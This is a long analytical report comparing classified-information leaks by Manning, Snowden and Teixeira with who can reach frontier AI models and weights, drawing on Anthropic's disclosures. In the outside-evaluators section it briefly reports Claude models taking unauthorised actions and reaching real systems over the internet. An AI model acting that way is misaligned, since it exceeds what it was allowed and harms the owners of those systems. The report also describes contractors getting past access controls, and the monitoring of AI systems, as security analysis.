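DCSA stopped periodic reinvestigations of defence contractors in May 2026 and now relies on continuous vetting, according to Smith (2026), in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors*. Contractor staff update a personal questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level, and automated checks cover the time between. Intelligence agencies still accept one another's enrolments only to a limited extent, so some contractors have to resubmit forms for the same people.

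The computer system meant to support this work is years late. The Defense Department began developing National Background Investigation Services in 2016, after hackers broke into the previous agency's systems, and planned to finish in 2019. Alissa Czyz of GAO told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that the department now expected to finish in 2027 or fiscal 2028 and that its schedule was still unreliable, according to EIN Presswire's *DoD Must Finish Long-Overdue Background Check IT System to Protect National Security*. She added that a Top Secret clearance took more than 200 days to grant, 80 percent longer than the government's target.

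There is also little public evidence of what happens after the software flags somebody. Contractors have pressed DCSA for figures on how it handles and resolves alerts, and the agency was collecting more information in September 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). Two months earlier, GAO had urged the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to act on GAO's outstanding priority recommendations, some of them about vetting (Jamison, 2026, *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges*).

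Even perfect automated checks would probably have missed most of the warning signs in these three cases. Such checks are good at finding an arrest or a large unpaid debt, but they cannot find what a unit doesn't report, and Manning's and Teixeira's units kept warning signs to themselves. Snowden's is the best case for faster checks, but the CIA's entry about him was already in a government database, and the problem was that nobody passed it on.

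### What the reforms changed

Some officials were widening access while others were trying to narrow it. Smithberger told the auditors in 2016 that NSA was also adapting its systems to a new computing environment shared by all the intelligence agencies, and to policies that favoured the need to share. This helps explain why the column on reading is the weakest in the table below. A dash means the reform was not mainly aimed at that effect.

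| Reform | Who could read | What could be removed | How soon misuse was noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department takes cables off SIPRNet, 2010 | Far fewer people could open the database | – | – |
| Limits on removable media, 2010–2011 | – | Writing disabled on about 88% of SIPRNet machines | Software reports each write where installed |
| Smart cards, from 2011 | Narrower only if officials define roles | – | Easier to trace activity to a person |
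| Executive Order 13587 programmes, from 2011 | – | – | Uneven: two of six components met every standard by January 2015 |
| White House measures, 2014 | Review of shared sites ordered; results not public | Second person for removable media, but not for paper | Independent review of administrators' records ordered; results not public |
| Secure the Net, from 2013 | Some administrators lost rights, but the total later rose | More people authorised to move data by 2015 | Monitoring of administrators incomplete in 2016 |
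| Defense Department orders, 2023 | Need-to-know changes ordered; effect unknown | Control officers for Top Secret material; effect unknown | New monitoring office; effect unknown |
| Continuous vetting, from 2014 | Can lead to the loss of a clearance | – | Faster for trouble in outside records, not for unusual reading |

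## Does access for more people mean more leaks?

The government changed a great deal after the three leaks, but not the number of people who can read its secrets, which hardly moved. Leaving that number alone was a mistake if giving so many people access caused the leaks, but reasonable if the cause was loose control of copying or supervisors who ignored what they saw.

If each of *n* people has a small chance *p* of leaking in a given year, the expected number of leaks is *n × p*, so doubling the number of people doubles the expected leaks only if *p* stays the same. That chance depends on who the people are, whether anyone watches them and how easily they can copy files, so a thousand well-supervised people may leak less than a hundred whom nobody checks. The formula also leaves out the size of each leak, which depends on how many files one person can open. "Broad access" can refer to that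 number or to the number of people who can open a given file.

### The three cases compared

| | Manning | Snowden | Teixeira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Army intelligence analyst | Contractor: systems administrator, then analyst | Air National Guard IT specialist |
| Site | Forward base near Baghdad | NSA sites in Hawaii | Intelligence unit on Cape Cod |
| People with similar access | 400,000–500,000 Defense Department users of SIPRNet | Shared files: everyone with TS-SCI, by officials' account. Administrators: NSA's figure is secret | JWICS users, number unpublished |
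| Missing control | Limits or alarms on copying to discs | Second person for transfers, alarms on download tools | Monitoring of printing, full reports to security officials |
| How the person was found | Told a stranger online, who reported her | Gave files to journalists, then named himself | Documents spread online, and the FBI traced his account |

Manning, Snowden and Teixeira could all open far more than their jobs required, as could almost everyone else on the same networks. The three cases fit the theory that broad access was to blame. But SIPRNet had at least 400,000 users in the Defense Department alone, many of them in units as careless with discs as Manning's, and she is the only one known to have leaked on that scale.

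These three cases can't prove what caused the leaks, because they were chosen for ending in leaks. They will share any feature that is common in classified workplaces, including those where nothing went wrong. A proper test would compare the number of leaks at bases that had the same controls but different numbers of people with access, or the reverse. No such study appears to be public.

Cutting the number of cleared people probably would not have stopped any of the three leaks, because an agency that wants fewer clearances starts with people who do not use them, and Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all did work that required a clearance. Limiting what each of them could open would have protected most of the cables and much of what Teixeira read, though not the Iraqi reports that Manning worked with every day. Controls on copying would have made Manning's and Snowden's leaks much smaller. Better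 supervision would have helped most with Teixeira, whose colleagues had seen what he was doing.

Officials who testified in 2011 about Manning's leak mostly blamed something other than information sharing. Kshemendra Paul, whose office promoted sharing across the government and so had reason to defend it, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the breach was "not principally about information-sharing challenges". Thomas Ferguson of the Defense Department said units had failed to monitor their networks and follow security rules. Senator Scott Brown, a lieutenant colonel in the National Guard, blamed the chain of command and said he could not have done what Manning did in his "wildest dreams". But Ferguson confirmed, when Brown asked, that hundreds of thousands of people could still open the unprotected material on SIPRNet.

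### The cables that WikiLeaks did not get

The State Department's cables come closest to a natural experiment, because the department posted 250,000 of them on SIPRNet while it sent 2.4 million to 65 agencies by other routes. The Federation of American Scientists took this to mean that WikiLeaks had not obtained everything. Patrick Kennedy, who gave the senators these figures, did not say that none of the 2.4 million leaked, and some of them may have been copies of cables that were also on SIPRNet.

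The same department sent out the same kind of document in both cases, but the mass leak came from the one collection that every SIPRNet user could search. This is some evidence against putting everything in one open database, but not against wide distribution, since 65 agencies must have had many readers between them.

The comparison also relies on one leaker, and it might have suggested quite a different lesson if Manning had worked for an agency that received cables some other way. The other systems differed from SIPRNet in how staff searched them and probably in how easily staff could copy from them, so the number of readers may not explain why the cables leaked from SIPRNet.

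### Who betrays secrets

Two larger collections of cases come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Defense Department set up in 1986. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) covers 83 people convicted of taking the department's information or other property without permission. All were arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, including leaks, up to 2015. Many people must appear in both studies, so the studies are not independent evidence.

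Most of these people were spies. Of the 83 in the Defense Department study, 63 passed information to foreign recipients or tried to, and only three gave it to journalists. The studies are therefore better evidence of who breaks trust than of who leaks whole databases.

Few recent spies were as young as the three leakers. Herbig found that 34 of the 67 people who began spying or leaking since 1990 were 40 or older at the time, and only 11 were in their twenties. Only 16 were in uniform, including four officers. In the 1980s, by contrast, more than half of new offenders were under 30 and nearly half were in the armed forces. Jaros and colleagues put the median age in their group at 35 and concluded that there was no demographic profile, except that 79 of the 83 were men. These figures give a company little reason to trust its senior staff and watch only its junior ones.

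Money was the most common motive in both studies. Of the 79 people in the Defense Department cases whose motives were known, 40 were motivated at least partly by money and 25 by ideology. Jaros and colleagues found little sign that debt drove the money cases and attributed them mostly to greed, which a credit check will not reveal. Herbig found that money had become less dominant since 1990, while divided loyalty to another country or cause and a wish for recognition had become more common. The wish for recognition seems close to what motivated Teixeira.

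One finding supports the argument that giving more people access means more leaks. For 74 of the 83 people, Jaros and colleagues found no evidence that the person had taken the job in order to steal anything. These people changed after they were hired, and for 20 of them a setback at work, such as a demotion, contributed to what they did. If trustworthy people sometimes become untrustworthy, even excellent vetting leaves some risk with each person admitted, so the total risk grows with the number of people.

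But the kind of access seems to matter more than the number of people who have it. Among Herbig's offenders since 1990 whose clearance is known, 26 held Top Secret and 11 held Secret. Yet by ODNI's count, only 42 percent of people with access to classified information in 2019 had it at the Top Secret level. These figures imply that Top Secret holders offended at about three times the rate of people with lower clearances. The estimate is rough, because the cases span 25 years and the population count comes from one year. Top Secret holders also have access to more material worth stealing, and counterintelligence officers may watch them more closely.

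Another 29 of the 67 had no clearance when they began. Some passed unclassified information, some relied on what they remembered from an earlier job, and others had an accomplice with access. A count of authorised readers leaves out people like Gwendolyn Myers, who never had access herself but transcribed secrets that her husband brought home from the State Department.

Clearance levels seemed to limit what people took. Of the 23 people in the Defense Department study for whom there was enough information to compare clearance with the material removed, none had taken anything above their own level. This modestly supports restricting what each person can open.

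The same study gives some reason to think supervision can help. In 32 of the 83 cases, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it. Twenty-one people had talked about what they were doing with someone who was not involved. The true figures may be higher, because the researchers relied on public sources, which often omit such details.

However, the study leaves out people who behaved the same way but stole nothing. Suppose that one cleared person in a hundred has serious trouble at work each year, such as a quarrel with managers. That would be about 29,500 of the 2.95 million people who had access to classified information in 2019, while the Defense Department cases averaged fewer than three arrests a year. A supervisor who reports every troubled employee will therefore nearly always be reporting someone harmless. Reporting may still be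 right, but security officials need other evidence, such as computer logs, to find the few who steal.

### Leaks from small groups

Some serious betrayals came from people in senior posts or small, specialised teams. Ana Montes was the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and spied for Cuba for 17 years. Harold James Nicholson, a CIA station chief who later trained the agency's recruits, sold Russia the names of his trainees. Giving fewer ordinary soldiers clearances would not have affected either of them.

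Harold Martin, a contractor, took more than Snowden by some measures. Prosecutors accused him in 2016 of removing 50 terabytes of data over two decades, on paper and in digital form, and keeping it in his home, car and shed. Jaros and colleagues quote a former employee at his workplace, who told the *Washington Post* that "Disneyland has more physical security checks than we had". Martin pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping national defence information, but nobody has shown that he gave it to anyone.

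More recent cases are similarly mixed. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, of giving WikiLeaks a large collection of the agency's hacking tools. Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, pleaded guilty in January 2025 to leaking documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran. In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider-threat division, and accused him of trying to pass secrets to a foreign government.

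These cases show that a small group can contain a leaker, but not that small groups are as risky as large ones, because nobody has counted the small teams that kept their secrets. A secret that 50 people know may be much less likely to leak than one that 500,000 know, but over the decades some groups of 50 will still include someone like Montes.

### How many leaks to expect from 2,000 people

A company with 2,000 operations staff could estimate how often one of them will cause a mass leak by starting from the government's record. The estimate would depend heavily on which part of the record it used.

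The broadest comparison is with everyone eligible for a clearance. The official totals for 2010 to 2019 average about 4.5 million people. There are no public totals for 2020 to 2023, but any number between 4 million and 5 million for those years would put the 14-year average between 4.3 million and 4.6 million. At 4.5 million people, 14 years comes to 63 million person-years of eligibility. Three mass leaks in that time is one for every 21 million person-years. At that rate, 2,000 staff would cause one leak in roughly 10,000 years.

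NSA's systems administrators are a much narrower comparison group. If NSA had 1,000 of them for ten years and one, Snowden, caused a mass leak, the rate is one leak per 10,000 person-years. At that rate, the same 2,000 staff would cause 0.2 leaks a year, or one every five years.

The figure of 1,000 administrators is much less certain than that of 4.5 million. It is a round number from press reports in 2013, and the later audit found that NSA had not known how many privileged users it had. If there were 5,000, the wait would be 25 years instead of five. The ten-year period is also arbitrary.

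Other groups give answers in between:

| Group | Events | Person-years | One event per | Average wait with 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone eligible, 2010–2023 | 3 mass leaks | 63 million | 21 million person-years | About 10,000 years |
| Everyone in access, 2010–2023 | 3 mass leaks | 41 million | 14 million | About 7,000 years |
| In access at Top Secret, 2010–2023 | 3 mass leaks | 17 million | 6 million | About 3,000 years |
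| Defense Department and contractors, 1985–2017 | 83 cases of any size | 128 million | 1.5 million | About 800 years |
| NSA administrators, ten years | 1 mass leak | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 years |

(The second and third rows extend the average of the published counts to years that have none. Manning counts in the third because she too held a Top Secret clearance, although SIPRNet required only Secret. The fourth assumes 4 million cleared people throughout, which is a guess, and includes some offenders who had no clearance.)

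The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 2,000, far more than errors in the totals could plausibly explain. The broad group includes many people who rarely open a classified file, such as soldiers the department cleared in case they were needed. Dividing three leaks by the whole group makes the risk from an active user look tiny.

The narrow group has the opposite fault, because it was chosen for containing Snowden, and almost any group looks dangerous when it is defined around a known leaker. A fairer comparison would include administrators at agencies where nothing happened. As an invented example, if 50 groups of 1,000 administrators had only one mass leak among them in ten years, the rate would be one per 500,000 person-years, and a company with 2,000 such staff would have one mass leak every 250 years on average. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the groups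 without leaks are counted.

Chance also adds a lot of uncertainty. One leak in ten years is consistent with a true average anywhere between about 0.025 and 5.6 leaks a decade. (This is the usual 95 percent interval for a single event, assuming leaks happen independently and at a steady rate.) For 2,000 staff, that is between 0.005 leaks a year, or one in 200 years, and 1.1 leaks a year. The interval for the broad group's three leaks is narrower, at 0.00002 to 0.0003 a year. The two ranges don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

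The count of three mass leaks is open to dispute. Schulte's leak arguably belongs with them, and so does Martin's theft if removing the files is enough to count. Using five events instead of three would raise the broad rate to one per 13 million person-years, but this affects the rate much less than the choice of group does.

The rate also changes over time. Herbig's figures show about two people a year starting to spy or leak in the 33 years to 1979 (68 in total), more than seven a year in the 1980s (74), and fewer than three a year from 1990 to 2015 (67). There are no official clearance totals for the earlier decades, so nobody can tell exactly how much of the rise and fall reflects changes in the number of cleared people. But that number would have had to more than triple and then fall by nearly two-thirds to explain all of it. Herbig attributes much of the 1980s surge to young servicemen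 who volunteered as spies for money, often without success.

Leaking seems to have grown. In *Why Spy Now?*, a CIA journal article, Wilder (2017) says leaking was not a leading threat when she first wrote about the psychology of spies in 2003, but had become one by 2017. Recorded cases rose partly because prosecutors began to pursue leakers much more often in 2009.

For a company, the arithmetic is more useful for comparing measures than for predicting when a leak will happen. Halving the number of people with dangerous access halves the expected number of leaks, provided the people who keep access are no riskier than those who lost it. Making each person half as likely to leak successfully has the same effect. Limiting how much one person can copy doesn't change the number of leaks but makes each one smaller.

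Two-person control should reduce the risk further, but by less than a simple calculation suggests, because accomplices do not meet at random. If one person in 10,000 is willing to leak in a given year, and the second person is chosen at random, the chance that both are willing is one in 100 million. But of the 27 people in Herbig's study who were recruited since 1990, friends or relatives recruited 11. Two colleagues who always work the same shift may also come to trust each other so much that the second signs without checking.

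### Spies who have not been caught

Mass leaks to the public are easy to count because publication reveals them, but spies for foreign governments try to stay hidden. The government's record is therefore much less complete for spying than for leaks like Manning's. A company worried mainly about secret theft should treat any rate based on known cases as a minimum.

Some spies go undetected for a long time, including 11 people in the Defense Department study who had been active for more than ten years before their arrest. Marta Velazquez, a government lawyer, became a Cuban agent in 1983 and recruited Montes the following year. Prosecutors indicted Velazquez in 2004 but kept the indictment sealed until 2013. A count of known spies made in 2000 would have missed both women.

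Herbig finds it heartening that long spying careers have become less common. Of the people who began before 1980, 37 percent spied for five years or more, compared with 18 percent of those who began since 1990. Better detection may explain part of the fall. But the study ended in 2015, so it would include someone who began in 2008 and was caught within a year, but not someone who began in 2008 and was still spying when it ended. This will always make the most recent group's careers seem shorter than they are.

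Nobody knows how many cases are missing from the record. Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more cases that remain secret or undiscovered, but offers no estimate. If the authorities catch half of all spies, the true rate is twice the recorded one, and if they catch a tenth, it is ten times as high.

### Does too much secrecy create too many readers?

Critics of overclassification think the government has to clear so many people because it classifies too much. When an official marks an ordinary document Secret, everyone who needs it for their work must get a clearance, including clerks, technicians and contractors, and the agency has to give all of them access to the network. If officials classified less, fewer people would need clearances, and the government could protect its real secrets more carefully.

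Most of the cables that Manning took were unclassified, yet nobody could read them on SIPRNet without a Secret clearance. By ODNI's count, 2.95 million people had access to classified information in October 2019, about 1.7 million of them only at the Confidential or Secret level. If officials stopped classifying much of the routine material at those levels, many of these people might not need a clearance.

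Excessive classification may also weaken people's respect for the rules. An analyst who sees the word "Secret" on documents that contain nothing sensitive will find it harder to believe that leaking the next one could get somebody killed. This is plausible, but the PERSEREC studies do not test it.

Classifying less information would have done little to protect the most sensitive material in the three leaks. American assessments of the war in Ukraine and NSA's methods of interception would have been classified under almost any system, and the government would still have needed technicians to maintain the computers that held them. Classifying less would mostly reduce the number of people with Secret clearances, who seem to offend at a lower rate than people with Top Secret clearances.

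Overclassification can also do harm unrelated to leaks by keeping information from people who need it. Its critics and the supporters of information sharing agree on this. Joseph Lieberman opened the 2011 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs by recalling the nearly 3,000 people who died in the September 2001 attacks, and he cited the Fort Hood shooting as a later failure to share information. He also credited sharing with military successes in Iraq and Afghanistan, where forces sometimes used intelligence from one raid in another raid within an hour.

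It is hard to weigh these deaths against the harm from leaks. Investigators can find the report that might have prevented an attack only after they know which attack to look for, while an official at the time would have seen it among thousands of others. The damage from leaks is just as hard to measure, because the government keeps most of its assessments secret. But withholding intelligence does enough harm that reducing the number of readers cannot be the only aim.

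Leaks can make agencies share less. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, predicted in late 2010 that WikiLeaks would have a "very chilling effect on the need to share". Kennedy told the senators that his department had avoided this by sending as many cables as before through its other systems. Susan Collins, who had called for access based on each person's role, warned at the same hearing that defining the roles too narrowly could bring back the old barriers by shutting out analysts who needed the information.

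## Who can reach frontier AI models and their weights today?

AI companies do not appear to publish anything like the government's old annual count of clearances. Such a count would also be hard to define, because a student who chats with a model on a website, an engineer who can open the weights file and a technician who replaces failed drives in a data centre all have some access, but could do vastly different amounts of harm with it.

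| Kind of access | Who typically has it | What the person could misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Using a public model | Anyone with an account | Its answers, as far as the developer's filters allow |
| Using a restricted or less safeguarded model | Selected customers, the developer's staff, contractors who rate answers, outside evaluators | Answers that a public model would refuse or could not produce |
| Reading the weights | Some of the developer's researchers and engineers | A copy of the model |
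| Administering machines that hold the weights | The developer's infrastructure engineers, cloud providers' staff | Whatever the machine leaves readable to its administrator, possibly including the weights |
| Physical access to those machines | Data-centre technicians, hardware contractors | The equipment and anything readable on it |

A person who uses a model, even a restricted one, gets only its answers. The weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud provider controls, so the developer can record the questions, block some answers and close the account. Someone who stole the weights could get around all these controls, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) points out.

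Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disclosed several of its own failures to control access. No rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's disclosures therefore don't show that other companies control access better.

### Restricted models

Some customers, such as biologists whose legitimate work resembles weapons research, need answers that the filters on a public model would block. Anthropic can exempt an organisation from particular filters after checking that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic says it still monitors how exempted customers use the model.

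Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national-security work, refuses fewer requests and runs in Amazon's separate clouds for Secret and Top Secret material. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that every user must have at least a Secret clearance and work on an accredited network, and that the company did not currently monitor their use. The agencies were presumably responsible for noticing misuse. The State Department made a similar arrangement when it put its cables on SIPRNet and left the receiving agencies to control their own people.

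Anthropic keeps some models for its own staff. In August 2026 it disclosed one, Model 2, which it described as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, a model that outside testers have used. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so its employees can use a more capable model than its customers can. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, notes that internal tools can also have fewer restrictions than the products the company sells.

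### How a Discord group used Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model generally because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In tests, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to improve their own defences. They were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

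On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of other people had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration. They belonged to a private channel whose members collected information about unreleased AI models. The channel was on Discord, the chat platform that Teixeira had used.

One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source said the group combined this person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI. The group then guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. Its members reportedly said they were curious and had not used the model for cyberattacks. They still had access when Bloomberg published its report, according to *A group of users leaked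 Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Anthropic said only that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through an outside vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence of any effect beyond that vendor or on its own core systems. The accounts of the Discord channel, the guessed address and the Mercor data all come from Bloomberg. According to a newspaper report quoted in Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, it was not clear which vendor was involved.

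The inquiry was probably into an incident that Anthropic described in its next Risk Report, on 14 August. According to The Next Web's summary, Anthropic received an outside tip in April and then confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They had used several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, without the filters that block answers about biological weapons. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

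The Next Web does not connect this incident with the Discord group, but the month, the model and the use of a vendor all match. The two weeks of access also fit the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's report. Bloomberg described a single contractor's credentials and a guessed address, while Anthropic described several contractors and a flaw, but both could be partial accounts of the same events.

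According to Anthropic, nobody took model weights or customer data. The company could therefore end the misuse by closing the route, which it did on the day it found out. In 2010, the State Department took its database off SIPRNet, but this did nothing about the copies WikiLeaks already had. If the contractors had taken the weights, closing the route would likewise have done nothing about their copies.

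Anthropic responded quickly once an outsider told it about the access, but it had not noticed the access itself for weeks. The Army also learned of Manning's leak from an outsider. Anthropic had an advantage over the Army because it could record every request to the model, but such records help only if someone searches them for the right thing.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He thought that thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, and that each additional person made unauthorised use more likely. His figure is a guess, as Anthropic has not published a count. This case also doesn't support his argument very well, because the unauthorised users reportedly got in through a contractor who evaluated models, not through a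 company that Anthropic had invited to use Mythos Preview.

### The contractors who train the models

The August report also disclosed a much larger gap on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people employed by outside vendors talk to models and rate their answers to help train them. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on these platforms. About 50,000 people had access without these filters, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

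That is roughly a tenth of the Defense Department's SIPRNet users in 2011. Those users had at least passed a government background investigation, while the vendors vetted the contractors themselves. According to Anthropic, many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less sophisticated people it worries about, those with basic technical training who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. According to a footnote in the report, such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example in red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

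The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the filters and stopped the flagged conversations from reaching any reviewer. Anthropic could find them afterwards only by going back to the raw transcripts.

It did so by having another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

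This is reassuring about most of the 50,000 people, but less so about the kind of person described in Anthropic's footnote. Someone who had taken a red-teaming job to ask about weapons would have been hard to distinguish from colleagues who were paid to ask the same questions. Staff read at most 30 of the 378 marked transcripts from red-teaming, and the model that sorted the transcripts may also have missed some.

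Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about. Its February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and the company has since raised its risk assessment for that month from "very low" to "low".

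### Outside evaluators

Safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests also make it harder to measure what the model could do without them. Developers therefore give some outside evaluators versions with the safeguards switched off. These evaluators need access for oversight, but they add to the number of people who can use a less safeguarded model.

They also add computers that the developer does not run. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because an outside evaluation environment was misconfigured. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one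 of the institute's tests, in which the model had deliberately been given internet access.

Neither case involved a dishonest evaluator, so they are poor evidence about leaks, but they show that an outside partner can make a mistake that neither side notices. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model had unintended internet access 141,006 times in the misconfigured evaluation, and that Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records.

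Evaluators can do much of this work without the weights, by sending the model requests and studying its answers. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI said in October 2023 that outsiders used its most capable models this way, through an API, so that the weights stayed under control. An evaluator who wants to examine a model's internal workings may need more access.

Anthropic also plans to give outside reviewers nearly complete copies of its Risk Reports, with cuts only for legal reasons. Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, these reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The policy requires a review when a report covers models that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can also request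 a review, but it had not done so for the August report.

The policy also commits the company to sharing complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones with all "regular-clearance" staff. ("Clearance" is the company's own label, unrelated to government clearance.) Any of these readers could leak an entire report, much as someone with access to classified documents could. That would expose sensitive details about the company's models and defences, but it would not give anyone the models themselves.

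### Who can get at the weights

Access to the weights themselves is much more restricted. Any Anthropic employee who needs to read them must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically after a limited time. This restores the individual check on need to know that SIPRNet had removed, as long as the second person is willing to refuse.

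Many researchers may never need direct access to model weights. In October 2024 Anthropic was planning research tools that would let people work without it, according to the company's policy history (Anthropic, 2026). It also planned several internal clearance levels, with permissions based on each person's role. Susan Collins had asked the government for this kind of role-based access after Manning's leak.

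There is no public figure for how many Anthropic employees can request the weights. The company said in May 2025 that 5.2 percent of its staff worked on security or closely related tasks, but that group may include some people without access to the weights and leave out many who have it.

The operations staff are even harder to count because they work for several companies. In February 2026 Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as available directly and through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The list names only the services, so it does not show how many sites hold copies of the weights or whose employees maintain them.

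OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary, unreleased models to anyone except Microsoft. This is the closest OpenAI has come to disclosing who can reach its weights, but it did not say how many people at either company could do so. The statement is also three years old, which is a long time in this industry.

There appears to be no public count of the cloud employees who can administer the machines that run these models, or of the technicians who have physical access to those machines. The total workforce of Amazon or Microsoft would be a poor substitute, because most employees there do not work with AI servers, and some of the technicians who do may work for a subcontractor.

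Anthropic says it requires its partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. The published list of controls includes role-based access, approval before anyone deploys a model, activity logs, and "insider threat protections", which it does not explain. These requirements are sensible, but they don't show that partners have the controls in place. NSA had also reported most of its reforms complete before auditors inspected its server racks.

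### Which insiders Anthropic claims to stop

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard does not cover the insiders who are best placed to take the weights. The company adopted the standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It is meant to keep the weights highly protected against most attempts to steal them, including those by criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies.

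ASL-3 covers the company's "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. It does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access, or insiders whom a foreign state has recruited or coerced.

The labels "basic insider" and "sophisticated insider" are misleading because they depend on a person's access, not skill. A clumsy engineer who can request the weights counts as sophisticated, even though an accountant who is a gifted hacker counts as basic. Snowden and Teixeira both maintained the systems that held the secrets they leaked. The standard would not cover an employee in the same position at an AI company, with access to the servers that run the models.

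It is less clear how the published definition applies to a technician at a cloud company who can open the server cabinet but has no account on the machine. In the ordinary sense of "access", he has access to a system that processes weights, which would put him outside the standard. But if "access" means permission to log in, he is a basic insider, and Anthropic claims to be well protected against him. A great many people could be in his position.

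Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called this a minor revision. It activated ASL-3 the same month. The timing suggests that the company may have lowered the standard so that it could meet it, although the old wording may simply have been vaguer than intended.

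The policy left out the most capable attackers on the grounds that further testing should confirm the model would not make them much more dangerous. That reasoning makes sense for a state that already employs weapons scientists, but much less for an administrator with a grievance, who has no such resources and might give the weights to anyone. In February 2026 Anthropic gave a more straightforward reason, that stopping sophisticated insiders would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

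Sophisticated insiders at Anthropic fall outside the standard, but they still need a second person's approval to get the weights, and the company limits how quickly data can leave its protected networks. Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop them. When it activated the standard, it said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are far more ambitious about insiders than the company's own plans. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi welcomed a recommendation that companies protect themselves against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

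In version 3.4, that recommendation applies once AI can do the work of a company's entire research staff or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. A developer should then be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause catastrophic harm. According to the policy, this will probably require strict limits on what each person can access, close monitoring, or both. The policy also suggests security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

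Anthropic's plan for the same stage is to keep central logs of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees. It calls this "eyes on everything". The search would cover AI systems as well as people, because Claude now writes a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products.

Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own, because rivals with weaker protections might then overtake it. It makes an exception if it has built, or is about to build, a model that reaches this stage and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It would then require a strong argument, along the lines of those recommendations, that it had contained the catastrophic risks, and would delay its models if necessary.

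## Do lessons from leaked documents apply to model weights?

Snowden and Teixeira maintained computers, as operations staff at AI companies do. But they took documents, and stealing weights is very different. There was also no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft to learn from as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### How long a theft would take

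Model weights take up far more space than documents. For example, a model with 1.05 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, would take up 1.05 terabytes. Sending that file would take about 23 hours at 100 megabits a second, or about 97 days at 1 megabit a second.

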